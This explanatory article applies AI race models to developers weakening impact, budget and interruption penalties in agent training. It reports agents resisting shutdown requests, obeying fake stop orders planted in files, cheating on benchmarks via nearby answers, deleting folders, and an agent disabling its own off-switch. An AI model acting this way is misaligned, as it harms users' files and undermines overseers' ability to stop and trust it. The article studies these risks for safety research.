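# Race models and the dropping of safety penalties in AI agent training

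## Restraint penalties and the choice to keep them

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to work on a task. It runs commands, edits files and calls other programs, and it reads the results before acting again. Developers train such agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts tasks and receives scores. A restraint penalty is a term the developer subtracts from the score to discourage overreach, which means changing more, spending more or resisting control more than the task called for. These penalties can make an agent less capable, which gives a developer with competitors a reason to weaken them.

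Researchers have built formal models of races to develop risky technology, in which competitors decide how much safety to give up for speed. No published model appears to address training penalties specifically, so applying these models to penalties is an extrapolation, and they fit better in some respects than in others.

### Why training on outcomes favours overreach

In reinforcement learning on outcomes, the agent attempts a task many times and a program scores only the end state, such as whether the tests pass or the proof is complete. Common current methods compare several attempts at the same task, then make the actions in the better attempts more probable and those in the worse attempts less probable. The score doesn't depend on how the agent reached the end state, so an attempt that fixed a bug and wiped a folder on the way counts the same as one that only fixed the bug. If wiping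 the folder made the fix slightly more likely, training will make the agent do it more often.

*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) isolated this effect by training the same small model in two ways on TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. One version was rewarded only for the outcome, while the other was also penalised for each destructive command, such as deleting a folder and its contents. The outcome-only agents averaged 3.71 violations per attempt, compared with 0.66 for the penalised agents. The experiment is good evidence about harm, but because neither version solved much more than a tenth of the tasks, it is weak evidence about how much a penalty reduces a capable agent's performance.

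Overreach persists in much stronger systems. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang et al., 2026) tested nine current agents on assignments that were hard to do honestly but had a shortcut within reach, such as a colleague's answers in a nearby folder. Overall cheating rates ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. In one run, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at a colleague's protein designs, then opened the file with its next command. The range of rates shows that companies selling comparable products have ended up with agents that differ widely in restraint. The rates do not establish that outcome rewards alone cause the cheating, because the agents differ in much besides their rewards.

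### Impact, budget and interruption

An impact penalty reduces an agent's reward when it changes the environment in ways the task did not require. For example, a coding agent repairing one function might find that the user's unfinished edits conflict with its patch and delete them. The penalty would apply to the deletion even though the patch works.

The hard part is defining "did not require" without listing every possible kind of damage. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) does this by comparing the current state of the world with a baseline, such as the state it would be in if the agent had done nothing. At each step the agent receives r − β·d, where r is the task reward, d is the distance from the baseline and β is a scaling weight. The distance measure, relative reachability, is the average reduction in how easily the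 agent can reach other states, compared with the baseline. Breaking a vase incurs a large penalty because it puts every state with an intact vase out of reach. Breaking eggs also incurs a large penalty, but an agent whose task is to make an omelette receives enough task reward to outweigh it.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, generalised the idea as attainable utility preservation. They gave the agent a set of auxiliary goals and penalised any action that raised or lowered its ability to pursue them, compared with doing nothing. In small grid-shaped test worlds, five random goals were enough to produce careful behaviour.

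A budget penalty lowers an agent's reward for using more compute, money, time or access than the user or developer allotted, for example when a coding agent takes 50 steps on a job that allows 36. The idea comes from constrained reinforcement learning, in which an agent maximises its expected reward J while keeping its expected cost J_C below a limit d. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) applied this approach to small neural networks that controlled simulated robots. A standard technique called Lagrangian relaxation converts the limit into a penalty. As *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, training then maximises J − λ(J_C − d), and the weight λ tends to rise while the agent exceeds the limit and fall while the agent stays within it.

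Of the three kinds, budget penalties have the clearest record of commercial use. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) note in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* that some frontier models are trained with a penalty that grows in proportion to the overrun, and others with a fixed penalty for any overrun. Stating the budget is not enough to keep a model within it. In their experiments, a model that was given its total and remaining allowance at every turn, but had no budget training, stayed within its token limit in fewer than half of its attempts.

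An interruption penalty lowers an agent's reward in training if it resists, evades or forestalls a pause or shutdown. It would apply, for example, if an operator halted a coding agent because a production system was down and the agent first ran one more command to submit its patch. Current models occasionally behave this way. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu et al., 2026) inserted stop requests into recorded work sessions and gave seven models a tool for checking that a request was genuine. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of trials on one set of software tasks and 3.6% on another, where the worst model, Qwen 3.8 27B, failed in 11.7%. In some responses, models put the task ahead of the order to stop. Kimi K3 wrote "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget" after being told that its token allowance was nearly gone and that it must terminate.

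*Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong, is a looser precedent. It describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it rains a human shuts the robot down and brings it in, so going outside earns only 0.5 on average. The robot therefore learns to stay indoors, which nobody intended. Orseau and Armstrong wanted agents that learn neither to prevent interruptions nor to seek them, and they changed how the agent learns rather than adding a penalty term. They proved that Q-learning, a common algorithm, already has this property under suitable conditions, and that Sarsa, a close relative, needs a small modification.

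More recent work has also pursued the aim of an interruption penalty without using one. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes agents that Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained to be neutral about how long they run. In small grid worlds, these agents came close to the best possible scores for both neutrality and usefulness.

### The training reward and its weights

Put together, the three charges give a training reward of this form:

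training reward = task reward − λ₁ · impact − λ₂ · overspending − λ₃ · resistance to interruption

Each λ is a weight of zero or more that the developer sets. The formula combines pieces that researchers have mostly studied apart.

Training can also reward restraint instead of penalizing its absence. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes giving the agent extra reward in training when it did not revert a simulated user's edits. This bonus is equivalent to a fixed reward minus a penalty for reverting the edits. The fixed reward cancels out when training compares attempts with one another, so the bonus can be treated here as an impact penalty.

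The effect of the penalties depends almost entirely on their weights. Suppose that passing the tests earns a reward of 1, that deleting the user's edits raises the chance of passing from 0.6 to 0.8, and that the deletion counts as an impact of 1. The deletion then adds 0.2 to the expected reward and incurs a penalty of λ₁. Training discourages the deletion if λ₁ is 0.3 and encourages it if λ₁ is 0.15. The code includes the penalty in both cases, so an engineer could truthfully say that the company trains with an impact penalty. "Dropping" a penalty usually means reducing its weight in this way, and deleting the term is the extreme case.

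There is no natural cutoff for a responsible value of λ, the penalty's weight. Turner and colleagues found that side effects returned in one of their test worlds when λ was small, and that the agent never finished its task when λ was above 1, because finishing earned 1 − λ. They suggested that a designer can seemingly lower λ until the agent becomes effective, which reduces the risk of deploying an agent with too little caution. This is sensible for a careful designer, but the designer must judge when the agent is effective enough to stop lowering λ, and a developer whose rival has just released a better agent may well judge differently. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) lists the lack of any principled way to choose λ among the method's main limitations. "Full strength" is therefore a relative term, and its most useful reading is the weight a developer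 would choose if it had no rivals.

Competitive pressure can also act on settings other than the penalty weight λ. Overman and Bayati replace the fixed weight with a controller that raises λ after each harmful outcome and lowers it after safe ones, to hold the long-run rate of harm at a target. A developer could weaken this system by accepting a higher target, just as a developer with a budget constraint could raise the limit d and leave λ alone. A falling weight does not always mean weaker restraint. Li and Shi phase out their penalties once the agent complies reliably, and what matters then is whether the trained agent keeps behaving safely.

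### Race models, and how penalties fit into them

A race model reduces a competition to its players, the choices open to each, and the payoffs that follow from every combination of choices. Take two developers who compete for a prize worth 10. Each either keeps its penalties at full strength or lowers them. If they choose alike, each wins half the time; a developer that lowers them alone wins 80% of the time. When the winner's agent has weakened penalties there is a one-in-five chance of a disaster that destroys the prize, and the loser gets nothing in any case. The expected payoffs, with developer A's first, are these:

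| | B keeps | B lowers |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps** | 5, 5 | 2, 6.4 |
| **A lowers** | 6.4, 2 | 4, 4 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. In this table, it is not an equilibrium for both developers to keep their penalties at full strength, since either could go from 5 to 6.4 by lowering its own. It is an equilibrium for both to lower them, since a developer that went back to full strength alone would fall from 4 to 2. Each then gets 4, although each would get 5 if both kept their penalties, so the equilibrium is a prediction of what they will do, not a recommendation. The prediction also depends on the numbers. If a developer that lowers its penalties alone wins only 55% of the time, it gets 4.4 instead of 5, and both keeping their penalties becomes an equilibrium.

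Actual race models allow finer choices. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model teams that each pick a safety level anywhere between 0 and 1, where more safety means a lower score in the race. They remark that teams might reach the equilibrium in practice by each reducing safety little by little in response to the others. Penalties fit this pattern well because a developer can reduce a penalty's weight by a few per cent at a time.

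In a race model, "safety" corresponds to a developer keeping the restraint penalties at full strength. The speed or performance that safety uses up corresponds to the capability cost, c, which is the performance the developer gives up by doing so.

The weakest part of this translation is the link between the penalty and the risk. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team's safety level is defined as the probability that its project succeeds without disaster if the team wins. A penalty has no such built-in link to risk. Krakovna and colleagues showed that a badly chosen baseline produces new misbehaviour. One agent earned its reward by saving a vase from a conveyor belt, then put the vase back to be smashed because it broke in the baseline world. In one version of attainable utility preservation, Turner and colleagues' agent disabled its own off-switch. The penalty measured effects only one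 step ahead, when the agent would still have been running anyway, so disabling the switch counted as very little change.

Trained caution may also fail to generalize. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that models trained to ask before risky actions can tie the habit to particular tool names and lose much of it when the tools are new.

A penalty for ignoring interruptions also has to account for who gives the order. Biyani and colleagues first ran their test without giving agents a way to check stop requests, and they also hid false requests in files that the agents had to read. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which seldom ignored a genuine request, obeyed 26 of the 32 false ones. Qwen 3.8 27B obeyed no false requests, but it ignored 47.5% of the genuine ones on the same benchmark. DeepSeek V4 Pro did fairly well on both counts, so the trade-off is not inevitable. Still, a penalty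 for every failure to stop, whoever gave the order, would probably make an agent behave more like Gemini, so that anyone who can write to a file it reads could halt its work. To the extent that a penalty does not have its intended effect, a developer that drops it gives up less safety than it would in a race model.

A race model also has a single safety level, whereas the training reward has three penalty weights that can change independently. A budget penalty reduces capability fairly directly, since Lamb and colleagues found that agents generally solve more tasks when they spend more. An impact penalty reduces it only where the destructive route is also the effective one. An interruption penalty may not lower scores on an ordinary benchmark, where nobody tells the agent to stop, unless it makes the agent hesitant in general. A developer under pressure could keep one penalty intact and cut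 another to almost nothing, and a single safety level would not show the difference.

The penalties also differ in whom they protect. Overspending mostly hurts whoever pays the bill, often a customer who will notice, or the developer itself. Deleted files hurt the user first, though an agent with wide access can also harm people who never chose to use it. Resistance to shutdown is a nuisance in a coding session, but in a very capable system it could put everyone at risk, including the developer's rivals. These race models assume that a disaster reduces every party's payoff to zero. That assumption fits the interruption penalty best, fits the impact penalty in its more serious cases, and hardly fits the budget penalty at all.

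## The basic race model applied to penalty strength

Teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model can choose any level of safety, so the model predicts both whether safety falls and how far. Newer economic work still cites it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), for instance, cites it for the point that the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe.

### The rules of the race

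In the model, n teams compete to build AI. Each has a capability x, its speed in developing AI before it takes any precautions. This capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and µ, independently of the other teams. A team that chooses a safety level s, from 0 to 1, scores x − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster.

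A team gets 1 if it wins and its project succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins and succeeds. The enmity e is 0 for a team that does not care who wins and 1 for a team that considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) reuse the model in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* and give the example of e = 0.4, where a rival's win is 40% as bad as a disaster. They add that the disaster need not be existential, as long as it hits every firm equally, and could, for example, lead to a complete ban on the technology. An accident with one company's agent would therefore count if it led governments to ban all agents.

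The number µ sets how much capability matters compared with precautions. Going from no safety to full safety lowers a team's score by one point. If µ is 10, that point is a tenth of the range over which capabilities vary, and the more capable team usually wins whatever its precautions. If µ is 0.5, the point is twice the range, so a team that takes no precautions beats a fully safe rival, however capable the rival is.

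Even then, teams would not necessarily all drop to zero safety. *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group post on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, explains that a team that spends nothing on safety is trying to take over a world that will be worth nothing, and would often prefer a smaller chance of winning something valuable. In the model, equilibrium safety disappears only as µ approaches 0.

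### When no team knows its own strength

Armstrong and colleagues begin with teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own. They argued in 2013 that this was close to the real state of AI research, because organisations knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work.

Since all the teams have the same information, we can look for an equilibrium in which they all choose the same s. Each then wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε while the others keep theirs at s.

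The cut raises that team's chance of winning by ε/µ. The extra ε of score changes the result only if the team's capability falls short of its best rival's by less than ε. The team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of width µ, so the chance that it falls in that interval of width ε is ε/µ. This is true wherever the best rival's capability lies, so the increase doesn't depend on the number of rivals.

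Winning instead of losing is worth s − (1 − e)s, which is es. The benefit of the cut is therefore ε · es/µ. The cost arises in the races that the team would have won anyway, a fraction 1/n of them, where disaster is now more likely by ε. That makes the cost ε/n. At equilibrium the two are equal:

es/µ = 1/n, and so s = µ/(en)

Each team would gain by cutting safety a little if all the teams were above this level, and by adding a little if they were all below it. When µ/(en) is more than 1, a team would lose more than it gained by cutting safety, even from full safety, so every team chooses s = 1. The risk of disaster is 1 − s.

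### How knowledge of capabilities changes the result

A team that knows its own capability, but not its rivals', can fit its safety to its strength. Suppose that the stronger team always ends up with the higher score. A team of capability x then wins if all n − 1 rivals are weaker, which has probability (x/µ)ⁿ⁻¹. The cost of a cut ε is ε times that probability. The benefit is es times the rise in the chance of winning, which Armstrong and colleagues calculate as

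ε(n − 1)xⁿ⁻² / ((1 − s′)µⁿ⁻¹)

Here s′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. It appears because stronger rivals also take more precautions, which packs the scores more closely together than the capabilities, so that a small cut overtakes more rivals. Setting benefit equal to cost and cancelling gives es(n − 1) = (1 − s′)x. A straight line through zero solves this:

s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1

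Weak teams therefore take the most risk. They seldom win at their current level of safety, so the added danger lowers their expected payoff only slightly, whereas a strong team would be risking a likely win.

When every team knows every team's capability, the outcome depends on the gap Δ between the top two. Suppose the leader chooses safety s. The runner-up can overtake only by setting its own safety just below s − Δ, and winning at that level is worth s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up prefers to let the leader win as long as s is no higher than Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses exactly that level, or 1 if Δ/e is above 1, so it has to accept low safety to stay ahead of a close rival.

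The runner-up also cuts its safety, although it loses. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, recover this result as a limiting case of a more general model. In that case, the runner-up's safety is 1 − e times the leader's. When the gap is small, this is just low enough for the runner-up's score to equal the leader's. At e = 1 and a gap of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.5 and the runner-up's is 0.

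In a race between two teams with e = 1 and µ = 2, µ/(en) is 1, so without information both teams are fully safe and the risk is 0. If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = x/2. The more capable team wins, and its capability averages 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3 and the risk is 1/3. If both capabilities are public, the gap between them is below 1 in three out of four races. The risk averages 5/9 in those races and 5/12 overall.

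The table sets this case beside a two-team race with lower enmity and a narrower range of capabilities. No safety level goes above 1.

| What each team knows | Winner's safety | Risk at e = 1, µ = 2 | Risk at e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | µ/(en) | 0 | 1/2 |
| Its own capability | x/(en − e + 1) | 1/3 | 7/9 |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/e | 5/12 | 2/3 |

Ignorance is safest in both columns, but private and public information switch order. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the switch to how risky races arise. With private information, the winner takes large risks only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if all the teams are weak. The chance of that shrinks in proportion to 1/µⁿ as µ grows. With public information, a risky race requires only that the top two teams be close in capability, and the chance of that shrinks in proportion to 1/µ. Public information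 is therefore more dangerous than private information when capabilities vary widely, but it can be safer when µ and enmity are both low. Researchers have revisited this ordering in later models.

The extra knowledge also leaves the teams worse off. In the first column, where a loser gets nothing, each team's expected payoff before the race is 1/2 if no team knows any capabilities, 1/3 if each knows only its own, and 7/24 if all capabilities are public.

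### From safety to penalty strength

The model below extends Armstrong and colleagues' model to training penalties, which they did not write about, and is not a published result. Let x be the number of points a developer's agent would score without any restraint penalties, on whatever measure decides who wins the market. These scores vary over a range of width M. Keeping the penalties at full strength lowers the score by c points, so a developer that keeps them at a fraction s of full strength loses cs points and has a final score of x − cs.

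Dividing every score by c does not change who comes first. The score becomes x/c − s, where x/c varies over a range of width M/c. This is the original model with µ = M/c. Without information, full restraint survives when M/c is at least en, which gives a limit on the capability cost:

c ≤ M/(en)

With M = 10, e = 0.5 and n = 4, the limit is 5 points. Four developers whose unrestrained agents differ by up to 10 points would all keep their penalties at full strength if each lost 5 points or less by doing so. If each lost 10 points, µ would be 1 and restraint would fall to half strength.

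When c is above the limit, s equals M/(cen), so the points that each developer gives up, cs, stay fixed at M/(en). In this example, each developer gives up 5 points, which is half of full restraint if full restraint takes away 10 points and a quarter if it takes away 20. Whether a given loss is large depends on M. In a field where unrestrained agents differ by at most 2 points, the limit falls to 1.

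The limit holds only if developers do not know their own capability. Suppose c, the number of points a developer gives up for full restraint, is exactly 5, the highest value at which developers with no information keep full restraint. If each developer knows its own capability, full restraint requires a score of at least c(en − e + 1), or 12.5 points, which nobody can reach. Even the strongest possible developer keeps only 80% of full restraint, and the overall risk of disaster is 36%. If all capabilities are public, the leader keeps full restraint only when it is at least ec, or 2.5 points, ahead. That happens in about one race in three, and the overall risk is 39%. Developers that publish benchmark results with every release are closer to this case than to having no information, so M/(en) is probably too optimistic a limit for them.

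The fraction s also differs from the penalty weight λ that a developer sets in training. In the earlier example of the deleted edits, halving λ removed all protection against that act. An agent meets many such temptations of different sizes, and it loses protection against one after another as λ falls, so s has to stand for the protection that remains. The model's straight line, in which half the protection loses half as many points as full protection, is a simplification.

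A penalty may also not reduce capability at all. The policy researcher Miles Brundage, whose comments *Superintelligence 28* reproduces, doubted that safety and capability always trade off. Brundage suggested that the two might reinforce each other if the field moved toward AI that works with people over long periods. The c of a penalty would then be zero or less, and competition would give developers no reason to drop it. This is most plausible for a budget penalty where customers pay for every token, and least plausible for an impact penalty that rules out the only quick way to pass a test.

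### Who wins, and whose agent can do harm

In the model, the highest score always wins, however small the lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues call this a strong assumption and replace it with a noisier contest, in which a lead only improves the odds of winning. In most cases the noise makes restraint easier, because a small cut in safety then gives a developer less of an advantage. Markets for AI agents are certainly noisy, since customers also choose by price, habit and what their employer has already bought.

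The model's assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster is more troubling when applied to AI agents. It fits a race to a single decisive invention, after which the losers' projects no longer matter. But competing companies' agents all run at the same time, and an agent that resists shutdown may well come from the company in third place.

Emery-Xu and colleagues examined what happens when the loser's safety counts as well. They let a share γ of overall safety depend on the winner and the remaining 1 − γ on the loser, in a race between two states. Without information, equilibrium safety below the maximum is then multiplied by

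γ + (1 − γ)(1 − e)

The factor is 1 when only the winner's caution matters, and 1/2 when both teams' caution matters equally and enmity is 1. In the example with two teams and µ = 2, safety falls from 1 to 1/2, and the risk of disaster rises from 0 to 1/2. Safety falls because part of each team's caution now makes the rival's victory safer, which is worth nothing to a team with full enmity. The limit on the capability cost shrinks by the same factor, from 5 points to 2.5 for two such developers with M = 10.

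*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) went further by letting the least careful competitor alone determine the risk. Each player chooses how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the product stronger in the competition that follows, but if the loosest product crosses an unknown threshold, a catastrophe wipes out everyone. A player with tighter restrictions than a rival hurts its own chances without making anyone safer, so it loosens them. In any equilibrium where players do not randomise, they therefore all impose the same restrictions, and only the most reckless player's preferences determine which levels of restriction can last.

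In Polborn's model, having no restrictions at all is always an equilibrium. Safer equilibria may exist, but even these can be unsafe. Polborn gives a formula for the safest equilibrium when risk rises in proportion to how loose the restrictions are. For two players who value winning a tenth as much as avoiding a catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe is about 7% if having the stronger product is a moderate advantage (an exponent of 3 in the contest) and about 42% if it is nearly decisive (an exponent of 30).

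The version that applies depends on the penalty. A rival's restraint does not stop a developer's own agent from deleting files. But if an agent able to evade shutdown could do very large-scale harm, the danger would come from whichever developer had weakened its interruption penalty the most. Polborn's model fits that case better than the original model does, and under it a careful developer has less reason to keep its penalty strong when its rivals weaken theirs.

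### Choosing once, and knowing the risk

Each team in the original model chooses one safety level for the whole race. A commenter in *ai arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, objected that a lab's investment in safety can change radically, and may rise sharply if its leaders come to believe that their current work is dangerous. This weakens the claim that knowing one's own progress increases the risk, since a team with that knowledge could also become more cautious. Developers of agents can change course because they set the penalty weights again for every new model. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose their speed again at every date, and *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) studies players in a race of repeated rounds.

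The teams also know exactly how risk depends on safety. Even in Polborn's model, where the threshold is unknown, all players agree on the odds, whereas people who work on AI do not. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, describes a working group at an event held by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit. The group tried to list the conditions under which it would make sense to let AI systems build better AI systems. Suggestions ranged from fixing cyber vulnerabilities to making sure that the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer attributes this range to the participants having different scenarios in mind.

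Developers of ordinary products have little guidance either. In *The Perils of Agency* (2026), nine of 35 participants said agentic AI was too new for their organisations to have established practices, expertise or clear responsibilities for its risks. The developers were better at spotting risks from their product's intended use than wider harms to society. They are therefore likely to be worst at spotting the shared disasters on which race models depend.

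Expert surveys support some link between effort and risk. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk. They gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years under business as usual, but only five of them if developers and governments took pragmatic measures. Catastrophe included losses of more than $100 billion, so the term covers many events that would leave the companies in business.

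*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, reports that the median expert put the chance of an AI-related global catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 1% if AI advances rapidly and 0.08% if it advances slowly. These forecasts do not isolate the effect of any one safety measure, but they are far below the model's assumption that disaster is certain if the winner takes no safety precautions.

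That assumption matters a great deal for penalties. Suppose that dropping them entirely leads to disaster with probability p, and that partial cuts add risk in proportion. This is again an extension of the published model. Starting from full restraint and without information, a small cut ε still brings a benefit of ε · ec/M, but its cost is now only pε/n. Full restraint therefore survives when

c ≤ pM/(en)

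With M = 10, e = 0.5, n = 4 and p = 0.1, the limit for full restraint is a capability loss of 0.5 points instead of 5. Restraint also collapses much faster beyond the limit, and by about 0.56 points all four developers have dropped their penalties completely. In the original model, each cut in safety makes victory less valuable, which eventually stops developers from cutting further. This has little effect when p is 0.1, because a winner with no penalties still has a 90% chance of enjoying its prize.

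Each developer acts on its own estimate of p. If three of the four estimated it at 0.1 and the fourth at 0.05, the fourth would start cutting once the penalty lost it a quarter of a point, while the other three would still have no reason of their own to cut.

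## How large a capability cost restraint can bear

A simpler game than Armstrong and colleagues' model shows more directly how much capability a developer will give up to keep the safety penalties. Each developer either keeps the penalties at full strength or drops them, and a lead in performance improves its chances of winning but doesn't guarantee a win.

Economists call the rule that turns performance into chances of winning a contest success function. One common form depends on ratios. With scores x and y, the first contestant wins with probability xʳ/(xʳ + yʳ), so a lead of 60 to 50 is worth exactly as much as a lead of 12 to 10. Another common form, the logistic, depends on differences:

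chance of winning = 1/(1 + exp(−m(x − y)))

Chess ratings use a formula of this kind to predict results. The number m measures how decisive the contest is. If m is 0, every contest is a coin toss, and if m is very large, even the smallest lead wins. A developer that leads by one point wins 52.5% of the time at m = 0.1 and 73.1% of the time at m = 1. The exponents of 3 and 30 in Polborn's contest play the same role.

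The logistic form suits AI agents reasonably well, because people usually compare benchmark scores by subtracting them. It is less convincing near the top of a benchmark, because an agent that goes from 90% to 95% makes half as many mistakes, and a customer may value that more than a rise from 50% to 55%.

### Two developers and two choices

The following game is an original, unpublished calculation. Two equally capable developers compete once for a prize worth 1. Dropping the safety penalties adds c to a developer's performance. If both developers make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one drops its penalties, it leads by c and wins with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−mc)). A winner that kept its penalties causes no disaster, but one that dropped them causes a disaster with probability d, which leaves both developers with nothing. Enmity is 1, so a developer also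 gets nothing when its rival wins safely.

The table shows one developer's expected payoff as a formula and for three values of d. In all three columns mc is 1, so p is 0.731.

| Choices | Payoff | d = 0.2 | d = 0.4 | d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It drops, the rival keeps | p(1 − d) | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| It keeps, the rival drops | 1 − p | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
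| Both drop | (1 − d)/2 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

Against a rival that keeps its penalties, dropping is better when p(1 − d) is more than 1/2, which means that d is less than 1 − 1/(2p). Since 1/p equals 1 + exp(−mc), the condition becomes

d < (1 − exp(−mc))/2

Against a rival that drops its penalties, dropping is better when (1 − d)/2 is more than 1 − p, which means that d is less than 2p − 1. This can also be written as

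d < tanh(mc/2)

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which rises from 0 towards 1 as mc grows.

The tanh limit is always the higher of the two. Whatever its rival does, a developer does best by dropping its penalties when d is below both limits and by keeping them when d is above both. When d is between the limits, each developer does best by matching the other.

| mc | Chance of winning after dropping alone | Lower limit on d | Upper limit on d |
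|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.048 | 0.050 |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 0.197 | 0.245 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.316 | 0.462 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.432 | 0.762 |

The limits differ because dropping the penalties raises the chance of winning by a larger factor against a rival that has already dropped its own. At mc = 1, the chance rises from 50% to 73% against a careful rival, a factor of 1.46, and from 27% to 50% against a careless one, a factor of 1.86. In both cases, dropping the penalties multiplies the value of winning by 1 − d.

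### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

At d = 0.2, the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each gains by dropping the penalties whatever the other does, but when both drop them, each gets 0.40 instead of the 0.50 it would get if both kept them. Trust doesn't help, because even a developer that is certain its rival will keep the penalties would get 0.58 by dropping its own and only 0.50 by keeping them.

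At d = 0.4, the same developers are in a stag hunt. The game is named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all take part, while each could catch a hare alone, so it is best to hunt the stag if the others do and a hare if they don't. There are now two Nash equilibria, one where both developers keep their penalties and one where both drop them, and each developer's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. With these numbers, a developer should keep its penalties if it thinks its rival is more than 34% likely to do the same. At d = 0.33, barely above the lower limit, that threshold would be 87%.

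When the penalties reduce capability only slightly, the stag hunt exists for only a narrow range of d. At mc = 0.1, that range is between 0.048 and 0.050, and outside it a developer's best choice doesn't depend on what its rival does. Coordination between developers therefore matters most when restraint sacrifices a lot of capability or the market is decisive.

Solving the formulas for c gives the largest capability cost at which developers still keep their penalties. It is an equilibrium for both developers to keep them as long as c is at most −ln(1 − 2d)/m. Keeping them is each developer's best choice, whatever its rival does, as long as c is below ln((1 + d)/(1 − d))/m. For small d, both limits are close to 2d/m. If m is set to 4/M, this matches the limit pM/(en) found earlier for penalties whose removal only sometimes causes disaster. With M = 10, m is 0.4, so the largest cost is about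 0.5 points when d is 0.1 and about 0.05 points when d is 0.01.

If d is 0.5 or more, mutual restraint is an equilibrium at any capability cost. Even if dropping its penalties made a developer sure to win, it would then lose the prize at least half the time, and it already wins half the time by keeping them. If c is large enough, though, mutual dropping can also be an equilibrium at these values of d.

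Lower enmity makes restraint easier. At e = 0.5 and mc = 1, the limits on d fall from 0.316 and 0.462 to 0.158 and 0.300.

The game also assumes that only the winner's agent can cause a disaster. Suppose instead that each agent trained without penalties causes one with probability d, independently, whether or not its developer wins. At full enmity neither limit changes, because the danger from the rival's agent reduces a developer's payoff by the same proportion whether it keeps or drops its own penalties. But if both developers drop their penalties at d = 0.2, the overall risk of disaster is 36% instead of 20%.

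The result is different if one careless developer is enough to create the whole danger, as in Polborn's model. A developer facing a careless rival then drops its own penalties at any d below 1, so it is always an equilibrium for both to drop them.

### When developers underestimate the danger

If mc = 1 and the true d is 0.5, each developer does best to keep its penalties whatever the other does. But if both believe that d is 0.3, both drop them, and each expects a payoff of 0.35 but gets 0.25. The cause is a mistaken belief about the danger, which better evidence would be enough to correct, although from outside the situation looks like a prisoner's dilemma. If the true d were 0.3, both developers would still drop their penalties even with better evidence.

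One developer's mistake can lead both developers to drop their safety penalties. Suppose the true d is 0.4 but one developer estimates it at 0.3 and drops its penalties. Its better-informed rival, expecting this, does best to drop its own too, because its expected payoff is 0.30 if it drops them and 0.27 if it keeps them. If each of two developers independently had a one-in-four chance of making this error, there would be a 44% chance that at least one made it. If the true d were 0.5, the well-informed developer would keep its penalties even against a careless rival, but there would still be a 37% chance that the careless developer wins and its agent then causes a disaster.

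### What impact penalties have cost in experiments

To measure c, a developer would compare the same agent trained with and without penalties. Li and Shi came close to this in their TerminalBench experiment, which used a 4-billion-parameter model. When a command broke one of a fixed set of rules, training made that command less likely, and a separate reward depended on whether the task succeeded. Averaged over five training runs, the penalised agent solved 9.7% of the tasks and the agent trained only on outcomes solved 12.2%. The penalised agent issued about 13 productive commands per attempt, compared with about four for the other agent, so it did not avoid violations by staying idle.

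The difference of 2.5 points is well within the noise. The standard deviations between runs were 6.0 and 7.6 points, which gives a rough 95% interval from a gain of 7 points to a loss of 12. A loss of 12 points is about as much as the outcome-only agent solved in total. In the game, with m = 0.4, a real loss of 2.5 points would make mc equal to 1, and mutual restraint would require a d of at least 0.316. With no loss, mutual restraint would hold at any d. The experiment can't distinguish between these cases.

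Li and Shi found that restraint caused little or no loss of capability in simpler simulated tasks in system administration and customer service, using models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Agents trained on outcomes alone broke the rules in nearly every attempt, while the full method brought violations close to zero and kept success rates high. Because an agent could follow the rules, such as reading a file before changing it, and still finish the job, any loss was likely to be small from the start.

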